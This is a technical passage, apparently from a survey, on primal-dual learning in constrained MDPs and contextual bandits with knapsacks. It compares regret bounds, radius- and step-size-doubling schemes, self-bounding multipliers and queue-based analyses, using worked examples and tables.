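### Restoring states, actions and episode length

In larger problems, the size of the CMDP matters more than either margin. The published bounds, without constants and logarithms, are:

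- S-OPS with the original safe policy has regret L²|X|√(|A|T)/d + L|X|³|A|/d.
- The MA-OPS search takes L²|X|²|A|/(dρ) episodes, each of which can lose up to L in reward.
- After the search, MA-OPS has the S-OPS regret bound with ρ in place of d.

The CMDP in the earlier example has 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ρ = 1, which is a per-round margin of 0.1. If the safe policy has d = 0.2, or 0.02 per round, the search may need 4 million exploratory episodes and 20 million episodes in total. The learner also solves new linear programs after every exploratory episode, so computing time may become a problem before the amount of data does.

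The table compares the regret bounds for this CMDP.

| Episodes T | Largest possible regret | S-OPS with d = 0.2 | MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁸ | search may not finish |
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| 10¹² | 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |

Neither bound is informative at ten million episodes. The MA-OPS bound falls below the largest possible regret at about 36 million episodes, and the S-OPS bound at about 137 million. As the number of episodes grows, the ratio of the S-OPS bound to the MA-OPS bound approaches ρ/d = 5.

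### When the search does not pay

The search is clearly a waste if the run ends before the search does. The learner cannot check this exactly in advance because the length of the search depends on ρ, which is unknown. But it can compute L²|X|²|A|/(dρ) for the smallest ρ that would make a search worthwhile, such as 2d or 5d, and compare the result with T.

Searching also gains little if d is already close to ρ. MA-OPS guarantees only a margin of ρ/2, so it guarantees no improvement when d is above ρ/2. If the learner in the two-action example started with B and knew its cost exactly, d would equal ρ. With the published confidence widths, MA-OPS would still need about 29,000 episodes to determine that B should be kept.

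Sometimes d is small only because the learner has loose bounds on the safe policy's costs, a possibility that Zuo and Stradi mention. Measuring that policy directly is then a better first step. Li and colleagues' rule, described earlier, does this without violating any constraints.

A less obvious case is a safe policy that already earns a good reward. The S-OPS bound allows for the worst case, in which each safe-policy episode loses as much reward as possible. When rewards have fixed expected values, such an episode really loses OPT − r(π̄), where π̄ is the safe policy. Since the number of these episodes is proportional to 1/d, the loss from playing safe is proportional to

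(OPT − r(π̄)) / d.

This is the ratio that bounded λ* earlier. In the two-action example, it is 2.5 for both the original safe policy and B, so switching to B gains nothing and the reward lost during the search is never recovered.

If the original safe policy were a third action with reward 0 and cost 0.28, its ratio would be 0.25/0.02 = 12.5, and switching to B would reduce the loss from playing safe by the full factor of five. MA-OPS chooses its new safe policy by margin alone, so it does not distinguish these cases. The search is most useful when the safe policy has both a small margin and a low reward.

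### Setting a radius from the certified margin

The certified margin ρ̂ lies between ρ/2 and ρ, so a primal-dual learner can use it like any other valid lower bound on ρ. The main algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues can take ρ̂ as input, divided by L if episodes have several steps. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) clips the multiplier to [0, 2L/δ], where δ is the margin of some strictly feasible policy. MA-OPS returns such a policy, with δ = ρ̂.

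In the two-action example, ρ̂ = 0.067 gives a radius of 2/ρ̂ = 30, whereas d alone gives 2/0.02 = 100. The shorter estimation rule in the previous section gave the same radius, so the comparison with the floor is also the same. The search hardly helps in a run of a million episodes but lowers the radius considerably in a run of 100 million. The search takes up only about 0.2% of the longer run, even with the published confidence widths.

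The primal-dual learner that takes over may violate the constraints again, since the algorithm of Ding, Wei and colleagues controls only the total violation. This combination therefore suits applications where violations are unacceptable at first but tolerable later. If violations are tolerable from the start, the estimation rules in the previous section are quicker. If they are never tolerable, the learner should continue with S-OPS, which needs no radius.

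## Doubling the radius or the step size during learning

The procedures so far estimate the margin ρ and then use the crude bound λ* ≤ 1/ρ, which in the two-action example is four times too high. A learner can instead search for λ* directly. It starts with a small projection radius and doubles it whenever the violation exceeds what a sufficient radius would allow. This requires neither an estimate of ρ nor a safe policy, but each radius that proves too small adds some violation.

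*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) proves guarantees for a closely related method that doubles the multiplier's step size in one-step problems. No comparable result seems to exist for CMDPs with longer episodes.

### The procedure

1. Choose a small starting radius C₀, such as 1.
2. Start the primal-dual loop with λ = 0 and the current radius C.
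3. After each episode, add up the observed cost excesses since this stage began.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold that depends on C, double C and go back to step 2. Otherwise continue until the run ends.

As long as the cap C does not bind, the violation is at most λ/η, where λ is the multiplier and η is the step size. Since λ is at most C, a violation above C/η means that the cap has limited the multiplier. With η = 1/√T, this threshold is C√T.

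A radius slightly above λ* may still fail this test, because λ can overshoot λ* while the policy player is learning. Suppose that the test never fires once C reaches κλ*, for some constant κ of at least 1. The number of doublings is then at most

K = log₂(κλ*/C₀), rounded up.

Even with λ* = 1,000, C₀ = 1 and κ = 1, this is only ten. The thresholds add up to

C₀√T · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴷ) < 2 · 2ᴷC₀√T,

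so the failed stages together allow less violation than the last stage alone.

Regret adds up in the same way. The earlier regret bound came from comparing the multiplier player with one that always chooses λ = 0, so it holds even when C is below λ*. If the players' total regret in a stage is at most (1 + 2C)√T, the sum over all stages is less than (K + 1 + 4C)√T, where C is now the final radius. That radius is less than 2κλ* unless C₀ was already sufficient. Regret and violation are therefore of order λ*√T up to a logarithm, and the bounds do not contain ρ.

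Optimisation researchers have long used similar schemes. *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2014) describes the traditional rule, which puts more weight on the constraints whenever the current solution violates them too much. *Complexity of first order inexact Lagrangian and penalty methods* (2015) compensates for an unknown bound on the solution by doubling a parameter and restarting, which takes a logarithmic number of steps. A failed attempt in that setting wastes only computing time, whereas a learner acting in the real environment violates its constraints during the attempt.

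### The two-action example from C = 1

Suppose that T = 10,000, η = 0.01 and the learner always plays the action with the higher payoff. It uses a fixed threshold of 300 per stage.

| Radius | A and B scores at the cap | Episodes before the test fires | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 4 | −0.2 and 0.4 | never fires | 250 |

Radii 1 and 2 are below λ*, so at each the learner plays A in every episode until the test fires. At radius 4, it plays A about 833 times while λ rises from 0 to 2.5 and then settles into the optimal mixture.

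The two failed stages take about 2,000 episodes and add 600 units of violation. Reward is above OPT throughout, so regret falls to −1,500.

A radius of 4 from the start would have given a violation of 250 instead of 850. The floor, which sets the radius to 10 in a run of this length, would also have given 250. Doubling does reduce the payoff range, which is 9 at radius 4 and 21 at radius 10. The difference grows with the length of the run, and at 100 million episodes doubling still ends with a range of 9, while the range is 61 for the estimation rule with a radius of 30 and 201 for the floor.

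With the threshold C√T, the failed stages in that longer run take 100,000 episodes and add 30,000 units of violation. The estimation rule loses only about 2,600 in reward and incurs no violation, because it plays only B. Doubling therefore suits a learner that can tolerate early violation but needs a tight radius.

The test measures only signed violation. After λ settles, this learner still alternates between pure A and pure B, which adds 0.075 of positive violation per episode but never triggers a doubling.

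### A threshold that grows during the stage

The threshold C√T is the same at the start of a stage as at the end, so a learner with a long run waits a long time before rejecting a bad radius. The violation lemma from earlier allows a quicker test if the players' regret bounds hold after every episode. Let their total regret after t episodes be at most (1 + 2C)√t. If C is at least 2λ*, the violation so far is at most

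(4 + 2/C)√t.

In the two-action example, radius 1 fails this test after 400 episodes, with a violation of 120. Radius 2 fails after about 280 more, with a violation of 83. These figures do not depend on T. In a run of a million episodes, the fixed threshold C√T would allow a violation of 3,000 over the same two stages.

The quicker test guarantees only that a radius of at least 5 will pass, so it may also reject 4 and end at 8. Real learning algorithms have larger constants than this example assumes, and the threshold must also allow for random costs. But if a bad radius causes a violation of e per episode, the time to reject it grows as 1/e² and the total violation before rejection grows as 1/e, up to logarithms.

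### Why the step size matters

A threshold that ignores the step size can make doubling useless. For example, with T = 1,000,000 and η = 0.001 but the same threshold of 300, each stage ends when λ has reached only 0.3, whatever the radius. The learner restarts every 1,000 episodes, never plays B and finishes with a violation of 300,000.

The learner can solve this problem either by raising the threshold with C, as above, or by keeping the threshold and doubling the step size. With steps of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, the test fires before the multiplier reaches 2.5. With a step of 0.016, the multiplier reaches 2.5 after a further violation of about 156. The whole search accumulates 1,356 units of violation, compared with 2,500 for a learner that keeps η = 0.001 and never restarts.

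With no projection radius here, the step size becomes the quantity to guess, because it determines how much violation the learner must accumulate before λ reaches λ*.

### Contextual bandits with small budgets

Chzhen and colleagues double the step size in contextual bandits with knapsacks. As in the earlier knapsack problems with features, the learner sees a context, such as a description of a person, before choosing an action. Its average costs must stay below a vector of limits B. The motivating application is a fairness rule that requires nearly equal public spending across groups. Under such a rule, costs can be negative, limits are close to zero, and a free action may not exist.

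Their basic strategy uses a fixed step size γ and no cap. In each round:

1. The learner estimates rewards optimistically (too high) and costs optimistically (too low).
2. It plays the action with the best estimated reward minus penalty, measuring costs against a tightened limit B − b.
3. It adds γ times the estimated excess over B − b to the multiplier, and replaces negative values with zero.

Two lemmas bound the results. Without logarithms and constants, and with λ* now meaning the norm of the optimal multiplier vector for the tightened limits, they give

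- an excess over the tightened limits of (1 + λ*)/γ + √T
- regret of λ*(Tb + √T) + γT.

A small step size lets the costs exceed their limits, while a large one worsens the regret bound. The tightening b has to offset the excess cost, so b must be about as large as the first bound divided by T.

The best choice is γ = λ*/√T, which requires knowing λ*. With γ = 1/√T instead, the excess is of order λ*√T. Tightening by that much reduces reward by up to λ* per unit, so the regret bound is of order λ*²√T, compared with λ*√T for the best choice. The factors multiplying √T are 6.25 and 2.5 when λ* is 2.5, and 10,000 and 100 when λ* is 100.

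The adaptive strategy finds a suitable step size in stages. Stage k uses γ = 2ᵏ/√T and sets the multiplier back to zero. It ends when the norm of the positive parts of the accumulated cost excesses, measured against B − b, passes

M = 4√T + 20√m · Υ,

where m is the number of constraints and Υ covers random costs and estimation error. Υ is of order √T up to logarithms and increases slightly from stage to stage.

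The proof first shows that the stages stop. Once 2ᵏ reaches the larger of λ* and 1, the first lemma's leading term, (1 + 3λ*)/γ with its constants restored, is at most 4√T, so the test cannot fire while the confidence bounds hold. This takes at most log₂ λ* doublings, rounded up. Each stage, failed or not, exceeds the tightened limits by at most M plus one round's cost. The number of stages is at most about log₂ T, so the learner can choose b in advance to cover all of them without knowing λ*. Adding up the regret bounds then gives a total of order

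(1 + λ*)√T,

up to logarithms, while total costs stay within the original limits with high probability.

### What the bound in λ* gains

Earlier knapsack methods have regret bounds proportional to OPT/b₀, where b₀ is the smallest budget per round. That ratio can be far above λ*, which is zero when the budget is too large to limit the choice of actions. Even with a tight budget, the gap can be large. Suppose a free action earns 0.5, every other action costs at least 0.5, and the budget is 0.01 per round. OPT/b₀ is then at least 50. But the budget allows at most one costly action in fifty rounds, so these actions add at most 0.02 to the average reward, and Chzhen and colleagues' corollary bounds λ* by 2 · 0.02/0.01 = 4. (Their version of this example gives the bound as 1/(2α) for a minimum cost of α, but the corollary implies 2/α.)

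The new strategy also handles smaller limits. With a fixed step of 1/√T and λ* as large as 1/b₀, the limit b₀ must be tightened by an amount of order 1/(b₀√T). This amount must be smaller than b₀, so b₀ must exceed T^(−1/4), which is the same order in T as Agrawal and Devanur's threshold. With adaptive steps, the limit only needs to exceed 1/√T by logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is 0.032 and 1/√T is 0.001.

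Regret probably has to depend on λ* if the learner must finish within its limits. Chzhen and colleagues sketch the reason but don't fully prove it. Total cost fluctuates randomly by about √T over a run, so the learner has to aim below the limit by about 1/√T per round. In the two-action example with a million episodes, aiming 0.001 lower loses 2.5 · 0.001 · 1,000,000 = 2,500 in reward. They also show that a method without multipliers has regret of order √T, with no factor of λ*, when the set of contexts is finite and an overrun of order √T is acceptable.

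### A threshold too loose to fire

The constants in M are so large that the test never triggers in realistic runs. With one constraint, T = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, M is at least 20,000, but the total excess cannot be more than 10,000. The learner would therefore keep its first step size to the end, even if it was unsuitable.

The theorem also requires some policy to satisfy the limits with a margin of at least 2b, so ρ ≥ 2b. In the two-action example, this holds only with about 55 billion rounds or more, even ignoring estimation error. The fixed estimation phase of Castiglioni and colleagues needed about 160 billion.

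Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose readable constants over small ones, and they met the problem in their own simulations. These involve 10,000 simulated people with court dates. The learner can offer each person a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and earns a reward when the person appears in court. At most 5% may get rides and 20% vouchers, and both should go equally to two groups. With the proven threshold, no stage ever ended. They replaced it with

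0.01 · m · √(T · ln(T(k + 2))),

which is about 32 for their ten constraints. The proven value is at least 197,000 at δ = 0.05.

The next table gives averages over 100 runs with the stricter of two fairness tolerances. The best possible average reward is 0.4688.

| Step size | Average reward | Share of people given rides (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4651 | 0.0519 |
| 0.02 | 0.4613 | 0.0492 |
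| 0.04 | 0.4571 | 0.0479 |
| 0.1 | 0.4502 | 0.0471 |
| Doubling from 0.01 | 0.4581 | 0.0498 |

Doubling kept rides within budget and earned more than every other strategy with a fixed step that also did so, except 0.02. It typically doubled the step once more than necessary, ending at 0.04, because the excess at 0.02 is still above the threshold. All strategies aimed to give rides to 4.5% of people, or 450. A fixed step of 0.02 gives about 492 rides, an excess of 42, while at 0.04 the excess is about 29.

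These results are encouraging but do not test the algorithm covered by the proof. The constant 0.01 was set by hand, and the tightening of 0.005 was chosen after trying several values. Someone using the method on a new problem would have to tune the test, which partly defeats the purpose of not having to tune the radius.

### From contextual bandits to CMDPs

A CMDP with one-step episodes is a contextual bandit with finitely many contexts, so the theorem covers the two-action example. With longer episodes, actions affect later states, and the learner must also estimate transition probabilities.

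The generic argument does not depend on the length of an episode. The regret bound holds at any radius, and the violation lemma applies to mixtures of policies in any CMDP. The argument still lacks a full proof with a usable threshold that includes the error from unknown transitions. The violation bound of Liu and colleagues for relaxed feasibility suggests how large this error can be. It has a statistical term of order √(nL³T) for n state-action pairs, L steps and T episodes, in addition to a term for the primal-dual updates that contains the radius.

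With 400 state-action pairs, 10 steps and a million episodes, that term is about 632,000 before constants and logarithms. If a radius that is too small causes a violation of 1 per episode, the first stage would take about 632,000 episodes to fail. In a run of 100 million episodes, it would take about 6.3 million, which is a more tolerable share of the run, but any later stages would add to it.

CMDP researchers have used alternatives to doubling. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) sets the cap to 2 divided by the per-round margin, so the user must supply the margin. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses the same formula but first computes the margin, ρ, by maximising the slack on its single constraint as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With a simulator, this is simpler than doubling and causes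 no real-world harm. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) achieve regret and positive violation of order √T under stochastic constraints without requiring any margin, which sets a high standard for a future doubling method.

Doubling has one advantage over an initial estimation phase because the test keeps running. If B's cost in the two-action example rises from 0.2 to 0.29 late in the run, 1/ρ rises from 10 to 100, but λ* rises only from 2.5 to 3.2. A radius of 4 is still large enough, and if it weren't, the learner could double it again. This practical benefit is unproven, since the guarantees above assume that costs have fixed expected values.

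### False alarms, restarts and a radius that never shrinks

Noise alone can trigger a tight threshold. Suppose costs are 0 or 1 and the learner plays a policy whose expected cost exactly equals the limit of 0.3. Over a million episodes, the total observed excess has a standard deviation of about 460, so it passes 300 at some point with probability about one half. A multiplier that responds to the observed costs pushes the total back down and makes such a crossing less likely. Chzhen and colleagues update their multiplier from estimated costs, which is one reason their threshold needs a separate term for noise.

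One false alarm at radius 4 in the earlier run would raise the payoff range from 9 to 17. It would also reset λ to zero, and another 250 units of violation would accumulate while λ climbed back to 2.5.

Some of the loss from restarting is avoidable. A learner that plans with a model can keep all its observed rewards, costs and transitions, because they are equally informative at any radius. The detailed pseudocode of Chzhen and colleagues resets only the multiplier. A policy player without a model usually has to start again, because it tuned its learning rate to the old payoff range. Keeping λ as well would help in the two-action example, where entering the last stage at λ = 2 instead of 0 would reduce the violation added by the final climb from 250 units to 50. The published proof does not cover keeping λ, because it starts every stage at zero.

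Neither version ever reduces its guess, so after a false alarm or a temporary rise in costs, the learner keeps the larger radius or step size for the rest of the run. In the court simulations, raising the step size from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered the average reward from 0.4613 to 0.4502, and a learner that had doubled too often could not recover this loss.

A ceiling on the radius limits the constraint violation that repeated doubling can cause. With stochastic costs and rewards, a sensible ceiling is T^(1/4), the radius that the floor would give. By the inequality behind the floor, the violation in the last stage is then at most of order T^(3/4), even if ρ is zero, and the thresholds C√T of the earlier stages add up to the same order. For a million episodes the ceiling is 31.6, which a learner starting at 1 reaches on its fifth doubling. A learner with a baseline policy, as in the setting of Zuo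 and Stradi, can use 2/d instead when that is smaller.

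## Leaving the multiplier uncapped

A learner can also run the primal-dual loop with no projection radius and no estimate of the margin ρ. If both players have small regret on every interval of episodes, the multiplier λ stays below a level of order 1/ρ or 1/ρ², a property theorists call self-bounding. This holds even under adversarial constraints, where no estimation phase can work. However, the published guarantees for CMDPs apply only to very long runs, starting at about 10¹³ episodes for a margin of 0.1, as in the two-action example.

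### Why a high multiplier comes down

Suppose there is one constraint and the policy player always plays the best response. Once λ exceeds 1/ρ, the most cautious policy scores more than 1 on the Lagrangian from its slack alone, while a policy that exceeds the limit scores less than 1. The best response therefore leaves slack, and λ falls. In the two-action example, this already happens at λ = 2.5.

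A policy player that learns gradually may keep playing A for a while after λ passes 2.5, making λ overshoot. The overshoot is limited if the player's regret is small on every interval. Suppose a run has a million episodes and a step size of 0.001, and regret on any interval is at most (1 + 2λ)√T, where λ is the highest value in that interval. If λ climbed from 7 to 11, regret during the climb would be at most 23,000. Each play of A scores at least 1.8 less than B when λ is above 7, so the player could play A at most 12,800 times. Each play of A raises λ by 0.0003, so λ would rise by at most 3.8 and could not reach 11. By comparison, the T^(−1/4) floor would cap λ at 31.6.

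The same argument works for any CMDP with one constraint. Suppose λ climbs from 2/ρ to a higher level Λ over n episodes without dropping below 2/ρ, and let R₁ be the policy player's regret over those episodes.

1. The most cautious policy would have scored at least λρ ≥ 2 in each episode, so the policy player's total payoff is at least 2n − R₁.
2. Rewards account for at most n of this payoff. The rest must come from slack, so the sum of λₜ · e(πₜ) is at most R₁ − n.
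3. But λ rose, which means that the learner exceeded the limit on balance. The update rule for λ implies that the same sum is at least (Λ² − 4/ρ²)/(2η) − ηn/2.

Together these give

Λ² ≤ 4/ρ² + 2ηR₁.

If η = 1/√T and R₁ = (1 + 2Λ)√T, then Λ is at most about 2/ρ + 2, which is 22 in the two-action example. Random costs add another term, also of order √T for a given size of λ.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove a version for m constraints and one decision per round, in which the multipliers sum to at most 13m/ρ. Their step size depends on the length of the run and the policy player's regret bound, but not on ρ.

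### Why ordinary regret minimisers are not enough

The argument above needs a regret bound for the interval in which λ climbs. An ordinary regret minimiser has a bound only for the whole run, so it can do badly on one interval if it did well earlier. Bernasconi and colleagues construct a problem in which this happens, with one safe action, two risky ones and three phases of equal length.

| Action | Phase 1: reward, excess | Phase 2: reward, excess | Phase 3: reward, excess |
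|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0, −ρ | 0, −ρ | 0, −ρ |
| Risky 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, ρ |
| Risky 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, ρ |

(The paper's description gives the excess in phase 3 as 1, but its proof uses ρ, and the calculation works only with ρ.)

Suppose the learner plays Risky 1 in the first phase and Risky 2 in the other two, while the multiplier is zero for two phases and then jumps to a cap of 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and 300,000 rounds per phase, the policy player's payoff is 300,000 in each of the first two phases and −300,000 in the third, for a total of 300,000. Always playing the safe action would also have earned 300,000, all of it in the third phase, and always playing either risky action would have earned zero. The policy player therefore has zero regret, and so does the multiplier player. Yet the learner exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every round of the third phase, for a total violation of 30,000,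 and this total grows in proportion to T.

The cap in this example is based on the true ρ, so knowing the margin would not have helped. Doubling the cap to 2/ρ doesn't prevent the failure either. If the first two phases are each twice as long as the third, the learner again has zero regret, and its violation still grows in proportion to T.

A weakly adaptive policy player cannot behave this way. Over the third phase alone, its regret against the safe action would be 600,000, and weak adaptivity requires regret on that interval to grow more slowly than T.

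Some standard algorithms, such as online gradient descent with a fixed step size, are already weakly adaptive. Gradient descent's regret on an interval depends only on the distance between its choice at the start of the interval and the comparison policy, which is bounded. Multiplicative updates aren't weakly adaptive, because they can make an action's probability so small that it takes very long to recover. In the example, Risky 2 enters the third phase with a lead of 300,000 over the safe action. The lead then shrinks by 2 per round, so a multiplicative learner needs 150,000 rounds to give the two actions equal weight.

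A modification called fixed share solves this by redistributing a small fraction of the total weight, such as 1/T, evenly among all actions after each round. The safe action's probability then never falls below about 1/(3T). With a learning rate of 0.001, the safe action catches up in about 7,400 rounds.

The failure in the example cannot occur when costs and rewards are stochastic, because the best policy does not change during the run. Bernasconi and colleagues note that ordinary regret minimisers are enough in that case if the learner can cap the multiplier. Without a cap, the self-bounding proof requires weak adaptivity even under stochastic constraints.

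### One known margin and one unknown

This use of weak adaptivity comes from Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer (2024), *Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity*. In that paper, the learner (for example, an automated bidder in ad auctions) has a budget and a return-on-investment target, which requires total reward to be at least total cost. The learner can always do nothing, at zero cost and zero reward.

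As in the earlier knapsack problems, the margin of the budget constraint is the per-round budget b, so the learner can cap its multiplier at 1/b. But doing nothing leaves no slack on the return constraint, because zero reward exactly matches zero cost. The possible slack on that constraint depends on prices and values the bidder does not know, so the algorithm leaves the return multiplier uncapped. Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer prove that this multiplier stays below 2/α, where α is the Slater margin for the two constraints together.

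For example, add a do-nothing action to the two-action example, treat the limit of 0.3 as a budget, and require reward to cover cost. The most cautious policy plays A 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing, which leaves slack of 0.12 on both constraints. The budget multiplier has a cap of 3.3, and the return multiplier stays below 16.7 without one. (Its optimal value is zero, because A always earns more than it costs.)

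With stochastic inputs, regret and the violation of the return constraint are both of order √T. The budget constraint holds exactly, because the learner does nothing once less than one unit of budget remains.

Under adversarial inputs, the usual definition of the margin requires one policy to leave slack in every round. This is unrealistic for a bidder, who is sometimes outbid on everything worth buying. Castiglioni, Celli and Kroer show that it is enough for some policy to leave an average slack of α over every window of k rounds. The bounds do not change when k is ln T, but regret grows to order T^(3/4) when k is T^(1/4).

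### Self-bounding multipliers in CMDPs

Germano and colleagues extended the method to episodic CMDPs with unknown transitions. In their algorithm, PDGD-OPS, both players use online gradient descent. The policy player takes a gradient step on the occupancy measure, then finds the nearest one consistent with some plausible transition probabilities. Its step size is inversely proportional to the largest payoff seen so far, so its regret grows linearly with λ rather than quadratically.

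Their Theorem 4 states that, if ρ is large enough, the multipliers for m constraints and episodes of L steps always sum to at most

20mL²/ρ²

with high probability, under both stochastic and adversarial constraints. In the two-action example this is 2,000, which is 800 times λ*.

The bound has 1/ρ² where Bernasconi and colleagues have 1/ρ because the two proofs treat the multiplier player differently. Germano and colleagues compare this player with one that always chooses zero, which shows only that the sum of λₜ · e(πₜ) cannot be far below zero. Step 3 above uses the fact that the sum must be well above zero when λ has risen. That step would also apply to a CMDP with a single constraint, so the extra factor of 1/ρ probably comes from the proof and not from the algorithm's behaviour.

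After each episode, PDGD-OPS needs the rewards and costs of all states and actions (full feedback) and has to solve a convex optimisation problem. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids both requirements. It uses only the rewards and costs along the learner's own path (bandit feedback) and updates the policy separately in each state, using a multiplicative update with fixed share. Its multiplier bound, 112mL²/ρ², has the same form but a larger constant, and equals 11,200 in the two-action example.

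### How large the margin must be

Both CMDP algorithms still have a cap of T^(1/4) on each multiplier as a fallback for problems with a very small margin or none. For the self-bounding result to hold, the cap must never bind, so the multiplier bound has to be at most T^(1/4). This gives the papers' requirements:

- ρ ≥ T^(−1/8) · L√(20m) with full feedback
- ρ ≥ T^(−1/8) · L√(112m) with bandit feedback.

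With T = 1,000,000 and L = m = 1, the first requirement is ρ ≥ 0.80 and the second is ρ ≥ 1.88. Since ρ cannot exceed L = 1, no problem can meet the second requirement in a run of this length.

Because of the exponent of 1/8, the necessary run length grows as the eighth power of 1/ρ, so halving the margin multiplies the run length by 256. The table gives the shortest run that meets each requirement when there is one constraint.

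| Per-round margin | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

At a thousand episodes per second, the bandit-feedback run for a margin of 0.1 would take about 500,000 years.

Part of this requirement comes from the fallback cap. The self-bounding argument in Germano and colleagues' proof itself requires 20mL²/ρ² to be at most √T, which holds from 4 million episodes in the two-action example. But a shorter minimum run would be of little use, because regret and violation are of order √T times the multiplier bound when the requirement holds. At 4 million episodes, 2,000√T is already as large as the number of episodes.

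If the requirement fails and constraints are stochastic, the fallback cap keeps both regret and violation to order T^(3/4), the same rate the floor gives, even when ρ is zero. The guarantee does not worsen suddenly at the threshold, because the multiplier bound there equals T^(1/4) and the guarantees on either side agree.

A failed requirement does not mean that the algorithm will perform badly. In a million-episode run of the two-action example the cap is 31.6, far above λ* = 2.5. The published step size is a more serious problem. Germano and colleagues set it to

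η = 1 / (100m|X||A|√(T · ln(T²/δ))),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For one state, two actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the learner played A in all million episodes, λ would rise only to 0.27. B would never become the better response, and the violation would be close to 300,000. The run would have to last about 111 million episodes for λ to reach 2.5 at all. The step size of Bernasconi and colleagues is smaller still and would need at least 19 billion rounds.

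A user would therefore have to choose a larger step, such as 1/√T, which the proofs do not cover. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that the multiplier would still stay low if the policy player learns quickly, but nobody appears to have proved this for CMDPs with realistic constants.

### The dependence on the margin that remains

Not knowing ρ also worsens the regret bound. For a problem with K actions and one decision per round, Bernasconi and colleagues prove bounds of order m²√(KT)/ρ on violation and m²√(KT)/ρ² on regret. A learner that knows ρ and caps the multiplier has regret of order √T/ρ. Over a million rounds of the two-action example, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 141,000 for a learner that doesn't know ρ and 14,000 for one that does, while the best feasible policy earns 250,000.

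The second factor of 1/ρ comes from the policy player. EXP3-SIX, the algorithm that Bernasconi and colleagues use, has a learning rate that does not depend on the range of its payoffs, so its regret grows with the square of that range. They point out that a weakly adaptive algorithm whose regret grew linearly with the range would remove this factor, but such algorithms are much harder to find.

In return, the same algorithm works under adversarial constraints. It keeps violation to order √T and earns the fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) mentioned earlier, up to the regret term. The fraction comes from a mixture that plays the most cautious policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and the most rewarding one otherwise. In every round, the cautious policy's slack offsets the largest possible excess of the rewarding one, so the mixture never incurs a net penalty and earns the stated fraction.

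Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with sublinear violation. Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and excess 1 in the first half of the run, while a safe action has reward 0 and leaves slack of ρ. In the second half, the risky action may leave slack of 1, so playing it throughout would have been feasible. Alternatively, the safe action's slack may almost vanish, and then the learner cannot make up for earlier violations. To guard against the second case, the learner can play the risky action in at most a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the first half.

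For CMDPs, the fraction is ρ/(L + ρ), and both papers guarantee it only when their requirement on ρ holds. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues add a result for a weaker benchmark, the best policy that satisfies the constraints in every episode, not just on average. The learner's regret against this benchmark is of order √T if the requirement holds and T^(3/4) otherwise.

A guarantee can be stronger when it is measured against the weaker benchmark, the best policy that is feasible in every episode. In the earlier example where B's cost rises from 0.2 to 0.29 for the last tenth of the run, that policy earns 0.032 per episode. The best policy that is feasible on average earns 0.233, but ρ is 0.01, so a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of this is 0.0023, about one fourteenth of 0.032.

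### The queue-based route

An older proof that multipliers stay bounded comes from the study of queues. Define Qₜ = λₜ/η. Without a cap, Q grows by the cost excess in each episode and never falls below zero, like a queue of unpaid violations. To show that Q stays short, queue theorists look at how Q²/2 changes. In one episode it grows by at most

Qₜ · e(πₜ) + 1/2.

If πₜ is the best response to λₜ, comparing it with the most cautious policy shows that Qₜ · e(πₜ) is at most 1/η − ρQₜ. The queue therefore tends to shrink once Q exceeds (1/η + 1/2)/ρ, or equivalently once λ exceeds (1 + η/2)/ρ. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the threshold for λ is 10.005. The user can run the algorithm without knowing ρ, which appears only in the proof.

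A policy player that learns gradually satisfies such an inequality only on average, so queue-based proofs measure the change over windows of about √T episodes. Qiu, Wei and colleagues brought this approach to CMDPs with unknown transitions in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (2020). Germano and colleagues report that the 2020 algorithm has sublinear regret and violation under adversarial rewards and stochastic constraints, given full feedback and no knowledge of ρ.

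The queue-based result requires Slater's condition and does not cover adversarial constraints. Germano and colleagues point out that its bound treats ρ as a constant, which hides the dependence on 1/ρ. If ρ shrinks as runs get longer, regret may grow faster than T, so having no explicit requirement on ρ is less of an advantage than it appears.

### Choosing after seeing the costs

*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier problem, in which the learner sees the reward and costs of every action before it chooses. The learner picks the action with the highest reward minus penalty and updates the multipliers by gradient descent. None of the multipliers, including those for budgets, has a cap.

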